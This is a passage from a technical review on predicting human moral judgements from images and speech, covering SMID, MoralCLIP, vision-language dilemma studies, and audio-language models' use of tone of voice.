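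Captioners may also omit morally important facts more often than other facts. *MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) reports that most captioning models refuse to describe morally negative images or sanitise their descriptions.

Better descriptions would help to separate these explanations. People who don't know the ratings could write detailed accounts of a few hundred photographs, covering facial expressions, posture, objects and what seems to be happening. They should avoid words such as "cruelly", which would give away their own verdict. A second group would rate the morality of each scene from the description alone:

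- If their ratings match those of the photographs, language can convey what matters.
- If the embedded descriptions then also reach an R squared of about 0.63, the captioner was the main problem.
- If they stay near 0.43, the text encoder is losing information that human readers can use.

Only a remaining gap between people's ratings of the descriptions and of the photographs would support the broader claim.

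The image vectors may also have an unfair advantage. Crone and colleagues found weak but statistically significant associations between the photographs' ratings and some of their visual features. If photographers tend to take darker pictures of sad or violent scenes, a regression could use darkness to predict the ratings without any information about what people are doing.

### A text classifier applied to pictures

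An earlier method, from *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* (2022), needed no rated pictures. Jeong, Park and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to embed more than 13,000 examples from the commonsense part of ETHICS, such as "I punched my friend", and trained a small neural network to classify the vectors as moral or immoral. They then applied the network to vectors from CLIP's image encoder, assuming that a photograph of a punch would have a vector close to that of a sentence about one.

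They measured success with a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding immoral pictures than to avoiding false alarms. These are the results for the version of CLIP they chose as their final model:

| Test pictures | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Their own benchmark of crime, antisocial behaviour and pollution | 0.96 |
| Real-life violence | 0.81 |
| Ordinary photographs (MS-COCO) | 0.67 |
| SMID | 0.59 |
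| Sexual and non-sexual photographs of celebrities | 0.43 |
| Pornography and other pictures | 0.24 |

The score of 0.96 is much less impressive than it looks, because all 2,172 pictures in the benchmark are immoral and a program that called every picture immoral would score 1. SMID is a fairer test because it includes good, bad and neutral scenes, and the score on it was much lower.

The largest version of CLIP classified the ETHICS sentences much more accurately than the smallest, but did worse on the pictures in SMID, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.59. One possible reason is that CLIP's training does not force the embeddings of pictures and texts to lie close together, so a boundary that separates the sentences well may be in the wrong place for pictures.

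In a survey, 172 people rated 100 pictures for immorality from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4.10 for the benchmark pictures and 1.91 for the ordinary photographs. Pictures that the classifier had flagged in ImageNet, a large photograph collection for training object recognition, had a median of 3.14, near the middle of the scale. An earlier program's choices had a median of 2.82. The method could therefore find some questionable pictures in a large collection, but many that it flagged with high confidence did not seem clearly immoral to people. It is now mainly of historical interest, since researchers can train directly on the rated photographs in SMID.

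### MoralCLIP

Condez and colleagues instead changed CLIP's vectors so that pictures and texts with the same moral content lie closer together. They first converted SMID's ratings into labels. For each foundation, they labelled a relevant photograph a virtue if its morality rating was above 3.5 and a vice if it was below 2.5. They labelled neutral photographs as neither and left out borderline cases, which reduced the set to 2,401 photographs.

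There were too few labelled photographs for contrastive training, so the researchers trained a classifier on them and used it to label pictures from two larger collections. Another program generated the captions, and each caption received the same labels as its picture. The final set had 15,000 pictures, 10,602 of them from ImageNet.

MoralCLIP starts from ordinary CLIP and adds a second term to the loss:

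L = (1 − λ) × L_CLIP + λ × L_moral

L_moral = average of (cos(v, t) / τ − s)²

s = 2 × (number of shared labels / number of labels in either set) − 1

The moral term compares pictures with the captions of other pictures. The target s is 1 if a picture and a caption have exactly the same labels and −1 if they share none. For a picture labelled as virtuous for care and loyalty and a caption labelled as virtuous for care and authority, the two share one of three labels, so s = 2 × 1/3 − 1 = −0.33. The best model used λ = 0.4, so 60% of the weight went to matching pictures with their own captions.

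This formula probably explains why the cosines between MoralCLIP's pictures and texts were below 0.1, far lower than CLIP's 0.2 to 0.5. With τ = 0.07, the moral term reaches its target of 1 when the cosine is only 0.07, so the loss pulls the cosines into this narrow range. Condez and colleagues instead suggest that the low cosines come from the focus on abstract moral content and from the inherited labels. Low cosines are not a problem as long as the ranking is right.

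The main test of the ranking was retrieval. For each query from SMID, the program ranked the other items by cosine similarity and counted an item as relevant if it shared at least one moral label with the query. The precision at each relevant item is the share of relevant items among the results up to and including it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only relevant items rank first and third, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

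| Search | CLIP | CLIP trained further without moral labels | MoralCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture to picture | 42% | 43% | 72% |
| Text to text | 39% | 41% | 62% |
| Picture to text | 40% | 42% | 64% |
| Text to picture | 40% | 41% | 67% |

The middle column shows that the extra pictures and captions made little difference without the labels, so the gain comes from the moral loss. Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP returned other black-and-white pictures, while MoralCLIP returned people in conversation, people working together and a person with a dog.

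The machine-made labels are a weak point. On a sample of 200 pictures, Cohen's kappa between the classifier and the majority of human annotators (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority. The result for authority was no better than chance, although Condez and colleagues say that the comparison validates the labels. The annotators also disagreed a lot with one another. Using SMID photographs as queries makes the picture results more trustworthy, but the text results still depend on inherited labels, so a caption that leaves out a weapon keeps the label "harm".

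MoralCLIP clearly improves search by moral similarity. It less clearly improves moral scores, because a probe can find a moral direction in the vectors even when their overall similarity depends on other things. Zhu and colleagues used regression to predict morality from ordinary CLIP vectors, with an R squared of 0.67. Fitting the same regression to MoralCLIP's vectors, on photographs absent from both models' training data, would show whether they predict morality better.

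### Dilemmas inside a picture

Generative vision-language models can look at a picture and answer a question about it. In March 2026, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether six of them decide differently when a dilemma comes as a picture. Their program generated 84,240 versions of 23 dilemmas and drew each as a scene in the style of a simple video game, with the text of the dilemma inside the image. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" in three conditions:

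| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Text | A written description |
| Caption | Its own description of the picture and its own copy of the text in it |
| Image | The picture, including the text |

In one experiment, only the numbers of people saved and sacrificed varied. With text, Llama-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With images, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B hardly responded to the numbers in any condition, but its probability of acting was about 0.1 with text and almost 1 with images. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained sensitive to the numbers in all conditions, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent.

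When acting would benefit the person deciding, LLaVA's odds of acting were multiplied by 0.84 with text and by 1.58 with images. Preferences for saving humans over animals and children over adults were strong with text but nearly disappeared with images.

Yang and colleagues attribute these changes to visual processing, since the caption condition usually gave results closer to those for text. They compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people. But the caption condition also adds a step, in which the model writes out the text of the dilemma before answering. In the image condition, it has to read the numbers from the picture and answer in a single word. To separate the effect of the extra step from that of visual processing, the researchers could show the text as an image without a scene, or let the model copy out the text while the picture is still in view.

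Some models may also have misread the text. The paper states that every model could copy it with over 95% similarity, but its appendix gives 84% for Llama and 67% for GPT-4o-mini on the trolley problems used to study combinations of features. These figures count refusals as errors. On the dilemmas that varied only the numbers, all models scored at least 95%, so misreading is a less likely explanation there.

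The claim that pictures bypass safety training rests partly on Gemini's refusal rate, which fell from 1.1% with text to 0.5% with images in one set and from 0.6% to 0.1% in another. These changes are small and the rates were already low, although the paper calls the original rate high. The stronger result is that a model can answer the same dilemma differently when it is shown as a picture, so the model's score on written vignettes does not show how it will judge images.

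### When the picture should change the verdict

In those dilemmas, the picture and the text describe the same situation. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested cases where the picture can change how people judge an action described in words. They paired 8,444 computer-generated images with 21,977 actions, and three people rated each action's acceptability from 1 to 5. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky, but the picture shows an overheated person and a concerned adult in a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral.

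Because several actions share one image, a model cannot do well by judging the image alone. The researchers took pairs of actions for the same image whose average ratings differed by at least one point, and checked whether six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, put them in the right order. The models were right in 53% to 62% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A single human rater matched the order given by two others in 72% of pairs, though this figure is noisy because each action had only three raters. After the researchers removed the actions with the most disagreement, the human figure rose to 80%, while the models' range rose to only 58% to 66%.

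When Park and colleagues replaced the picture with a grey patch, the models' ratings often stayed the same, even when their explanations had seemed to depend on what the picture showed. A model can therefore describe a scene correctly and still base its rating only on the text.

### What a still image leaves out

A photograph can show a man gripping a boy's arm beside a road, but not what either of them intended or what happened a second earlier, so the man could be kidnapping the boy or could have just pulled him out of the way of a car. Consent is often invisible too, since the same hold can be part of a wrestling match or an assault.

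Relationships are also hard to photograph. Crone and colleagues give the example of infidelity, where a picture would have to show that one person is married to a second who is sleeping with a third. A punch is much easier to show. SMID has fewer violations of fairness, loyalty and authority than of care and purity, probably partly because of this difficulty, so a model trained on it learns mostly about wrongs that are easy to photograph.

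When a picture is ambiguous, people fill in the missing facts. *Predictive cues elicit a liminal confirmation bias in the moral evaluation* reports that, in an experiment with 30 participants at Kyushu University, cues shown with SMID photographs biased how people judged them. An average rating of 3 can mean that everyone found the scene neutral, or that half saw play-fighting and half saw an assault. SMID includes the standard deviation of each photograph's ratings, so a researcher could train a second regression to predict disagreement and treat the moral score with caution when the predicted disagreement is high.

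A person who knows what happened can supply the missing facts in text, but a captioning program cannot. A good test would pair the photograph of the man and the boy with two captions, one saying that a car had nearly hit the boy and the other that the man was a stranger with a van waiting. People would rate the photograph with each caption, and the researcher would check whether the model's score changed as much as their ratings did. The image vector is the same in both cases, so any change in the score must come from the caption or from how the model combines it with the picture.

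## Encoding spoken descriptions

Suppose a phone records a woman telling a man, "Take the money, I want you to have it", and he takes it. If she says it sincerely, he is accepting a gift. If she says it mockingly, she doesn't mean the offer, and he should probably leave the money alone. If her voice shakes with fear, he may be robbing her. The words are the same in all three recordings, but the prosody (the pitch, stress, rhythm and tone of her voice) is different. People rely heavily on prosody. In an experiment on complaining, *Emotivity in the Voice* found that tone of voice had the largest effect on whether listeners took a statement as a complaint.

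### Transcription and direct audio

The simplest way to embed a recording is to transcribe it with a speech recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper, and embed the text. A researcher can then use any of the methods for written vignettes and can check the transcript by reading it. But the three recordings of the woman have the same transcript, so they get the same vector and the same score. If people rate the man's act 0 after the sincere version, −2 after the mocking one and −4 after the frightened one, the best single score is −2, which is off by 1.3 points on average however good the text embedding is.

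Transcripts also leave out other sounds. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, found that Whisper's transcripts of a set of calls missed 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events. Even a few wrong words can make a text model less sensitive to harm. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) measured this sensitivity as a drop in the model's safety score. The drop was 0.46 with correct transcripts but 0.28 with Whisper's, although Whisper got only about 2% of the words wrong in the harmful passages.

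The alternative is an audio-language model, which processes the sound directly. An encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, and a projector converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside the vectors of text tokens. A researcher can pool vectors from the encoder, the projector or the language model's hidden states. These vectors can preserve prosody, but also the speaker's accent, age and surroundings, which may be irrelevant to the verdict. A speaker's accent can affect people's verdicts too. *Is There a Foreign Accent Effect on Moral Judgment?* reports that listeners gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas when the speakers had a foreign accent.

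It also matters who is speaking. The woman's fear is a fact about the situation. If a bystander later describes the same events in a frightened voice, the fear may only reflect the bystander's mood, so a good moral score should depend on it much less.

### Moral judgement in SpeechR

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechR*, tested moral judgement directly as part of a benchmark of 3,366 spoken reasoning problems. They took the moral problems from ETHICS and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices, then cleaned up the texts and turned some into conversations. In one, the first speaker asks whether a project manager should report a colleague who uses company resources for a private project. The second says yes and describes the hostile workplace that results.

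The team gave instructions to filter out dialogues that did not clearly follow or violate a moral principle, such as honesty or justice. Microsoft's Azure speech software then read the texts aloud in American English at its default pitch and speed. Ten listeners rated a sample of the recordings 4.8 out of 5 on average for sounding human.

The table shows accuracy on the moral judgement items, apparently 600 of them based on the reported percentages. The other columns come from a separate test of added stress and emotion, which used a random tenth of all the problems, including mathematics and spam detection.

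| Model | Moral items | All tasks, plain voice | Stress | Emotion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 64.7% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| SALMONN | 50.7% | 34.4% | 33.8% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Mellow | 50.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 48.5% | 38.3% | 37.7% | 36.5% | 35.9% |
| LTU | 47.7% | 32.9% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 47.0% | 34.1% | 33.8% | 32.3% | 32.9% |
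| GAMA | 33.2% | 33.8% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 31.5% | 33.5% | 33.2% | 33.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o audio preview | 29.0% | 57.8% | 55.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 18.2% | 9.9% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| GAMA-IT | 12.0% | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.1% | 19.5% |

Five models scored between 47% and 51%, about what guessing would give if these were yes-or-no questions, as most in ETHICS are. If they were, poor moral judgement would not easily explain GPT-4o's 29%, which is below chance. The scoring program looked for an option label such as "A" or "B" in each reply, so it probably counted refusals and replies in the wrong format as errors.

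Yang and colleagues did not test the models on text versions of the same items, so Gemini's 79% doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, it lost by receiving the situations as speech instead of as text. All of these models are also several generations old.

To add stress, the team had GPT-4o pick the words that mattered most for the correct answer, then raised the pitch by 30% and slowed the speech by 30%. GPT-4o also chose an emotion to suit each text. The effects were small and inconsistent, with no change larger than 3.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues describe a moderate gain from emotion for Mellow and a slight loss from stress for Gemini, but each change is a difference of one problem out of about 334.

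Only about 60 of those problems would be moral judgement items, and the paper does not report them separately. More importantly, the correct answer stayed the same whatever the voice, so a model could ignore prosody without lowering its score. SpeechR tests whether models can judge situations they hear, but not whether they change their verdicts when the tone of voice should change them.

### Unheard, misread or unused

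A model might give the frightened woman's recording the same score as the sincere one for three reasons. The encoder may have lost the fear, the language model may have mistaken it for something else, such as excitement, or the language model may have represented the fear correctly but not used it in its answer. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, August 2026) presents a method for telling these failures apart. The third failure has a counterpart in text, where probes can detect a moral framing that does not affect the verdict.

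They tested four open audio-language models on recordings in which the words were the same or nearly so. One set contrasted questions with statements, and two others contrasted happy, sad, neutral and angry voices. For each model and set, they took three measurements:

1. Linear probes on the encoder and projector showed whether the sound vectors still contained the contrast.
2. The model's output layer, applied to hidden states at each layer, showed whether the language model already favoured the right word, such as "question" over "statement".
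3. The model's answers showed how much of the contrast it expressed.

For the third measurement, they compared the share of cases that the model recognised from audio with two text conditions. The baseline was the transcript alone, and the reference was the transcript with the tone stated in words:

recovery = (audio − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

If a model recognises 20% of angry speakers from the transcript alone, 48% from the recording and 90% when the text says they are angry, its recovery is (48 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 40%.

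The results cover eleven of the twelve combinations of model and set, leaving out one because the model had trained on the recordings. In seven of the eleven, the hidden states separated the tones well but the answers expressed only part of the difference. The clearest case was DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly but which answered "statement" every time, for a recovery of 0%. On one set of emotions, Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 43% and DeSTA recovered 59%.

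The four exceptions show that the other failures also occur. Phi-4's encoder lost much of the emotion in both emotional sets, and Qwen2.5-Omni represented it poorly in one. Audio Flamingo 3 had a recovery of 92% on the other emotional set, which left hardly any failure to explain. The evidence is weaker for intonation than for emotion, because the hidden states of three of the four models contained only 0.23 to 0.41 of a possible 1 bit of usable information about it, with wide margins of error.

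Peng and Nuchged then steered the models along the average difference between two tones, and the answers shifted in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. The share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised as angry rose from 37% to 100%. Activation patching between recordings in opposite tones also shifted the answers as expected.

These interventions show that the represented tone can affect the answer. But when the researchers pushed hard enough to recover every clip of one kind, the answers for some clips of the other kind changed too. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the models are biased against certain answers. If a model ranks the clips correctly but its threshold for answering "angry" is too high, its hidden states will separate the tones well, and any push towards "angry" will seem to restore the missing ability. The model would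 still be using the tone badly, but recalibrating its answers might be enough to fix the problem.

### Audio models as safety judges

Ivry and Watanabe's study of safety judges is closer to morality, since the harms it covers include harassment, hate and deception. They started with 100 harmless conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to add harmful content at five levels of severity. Speech software then voiced the new turn with matching emotion. This produced 24,000 conversations, which the models rated for safety from 0 to 1.

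Ivry and Watanabe measured sensitivity as the drop in the average safety score at whichever severity level was hardest to detect. They also measured how often the models put two severity levels in the right order. In the main evaluation, adding the recording to a correct transcript raised Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity only from 0.229 to 0.231, but increased the share of severity pairs it ordered correctly from 67% to 80%. Other models did not all improve in this way, and audio sometimes made them worse.

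Most of the harm in these conversations is in the words, so the researchers ran a separate test with matched text to isolate prosody. They also reversed the audio in 160-millisecond segments, which made the words unintelligible but kept the overall pattern of loudness and timing.

| Model | Effect on sensitivity, clear speech | Words masked | Effect on ordering, clear speech | Words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
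| MERaLiON-2 | −0.055 | −0.088 | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.005 | −0.007 | −0.087 | −0.076 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.015 |

Several effects persisted when the words were unintelligible, so the models respond to the sound itself. Ivry and Watanabe conclude that prosody is "measurable, but not automatically useful". The results are arguably less encouraging than that. Every effect whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero is negative, so prosody seems to have made the judgements slightly worse where it had a clear effect. All the speech was synthetic and in English, and real voices might give different results.

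### Newer systems and written descriptions of tone

Newer systems still have this problem. In September 2026, Mangla tested 28 voice agents on 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the correct action depends on the sound. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold the rules require.

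Across all the systems, agents carried out the routine request in 41% of the calls where the sound warranted protection, compared with 58% for a pipeline that worked only from transcripts. For the four leading systems, Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the average score by 0.04 and perfect decisions by 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. These systems used emotional cues well when the instructions stated the relevant rule, but showed no detectable gain from them when it was not stated. They may therefore struggle with moral vignettes, which normally don't explain how a frightened voice should affect the verdict.

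Models often do better when a speaker's tone is described in words. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, give the example of a child asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Leading models usually recognised cues such as a child's voice when asked about them, and responded appropriately when the text stated that the speaker was a child, but often ignored the same cue in the audio.

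*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to write down a speaker's tone. Two audio-language models had to find the best option for customers who sometimes accepted a suggestion hesitantly without saying what was wrong. Adding the recording to the transcript raised the success rate from 14.3% to 15.1%. When the models first wrote down whether the customer sounded satisfied and then used that note with the transcript, the rate was 39.6%. Part of the gain may come from the extra step or from greater caution. In a related test of text models, always labelling the customer as unsatisfied raised the success rate from 35% to 53%, while correct labels raised it to 68%.

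A researcher computing a moral score could likewise add "in a frightened voice" to the transcript before embedding it. The three recordings of the woman would then get different vectors. The method depends on an accurate description, though. If a model writes "nervous" for a terrified speaker, the text encoder will still receive the wrong information.

### Predicting moral ratings from speech

No published study appears to predict people's moral ratings from speech vectors. Even research on moral content in video can leave out the sound. For example, *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) classifies moral emotions on YouTube from images and text.

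A suitable experiment could use 80 short scenes like the one with the money, with four actors each reading every scene in three tones, for a total of 960 recordings. If 600 listeners each heard one version of 40 scenes and rated how wrong the act was, every recording would get 25 ratings. Using several actors reduces the risk that one person's voice explains the result.

The researcher would fit the same regression to vectors from the transcript, from the transcript with a written description of the tone, and from several stages of an audio-language model. The researcher should keep all versions of a scene together when splitting the data, and test the regression on actors whose voices were not used to fit it.

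The transcript alone has a known limit. If B is the variance between the scenes' average ratings and W is the average variance between recordings of the same scene, then:

highest possible R² from the transcript = B / (B + W)

With B = 3 and W = 1, the limit is 0.75. A more direct test subtracts each scene's average rating from its ratings, and its average predicted score from its predicted scores. A model given only the transcript predicts the same score for every recording of a scene, so any correlation that remains for the audio vectors must come from the sound.

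This correlation could still reflect how pleasant the voice is. Some scenes should therefore have an angry speaker defending a victim or a friendly one making a threat. Others should have a narrator whose tone is unrelated to the act.

Finally, the researcher should ask the audio-language model itself how wrong each act was. If its vectors predict how the ratings change with tone but its answers stay the same, the model represents the morally relevant tone without using it in its answers.
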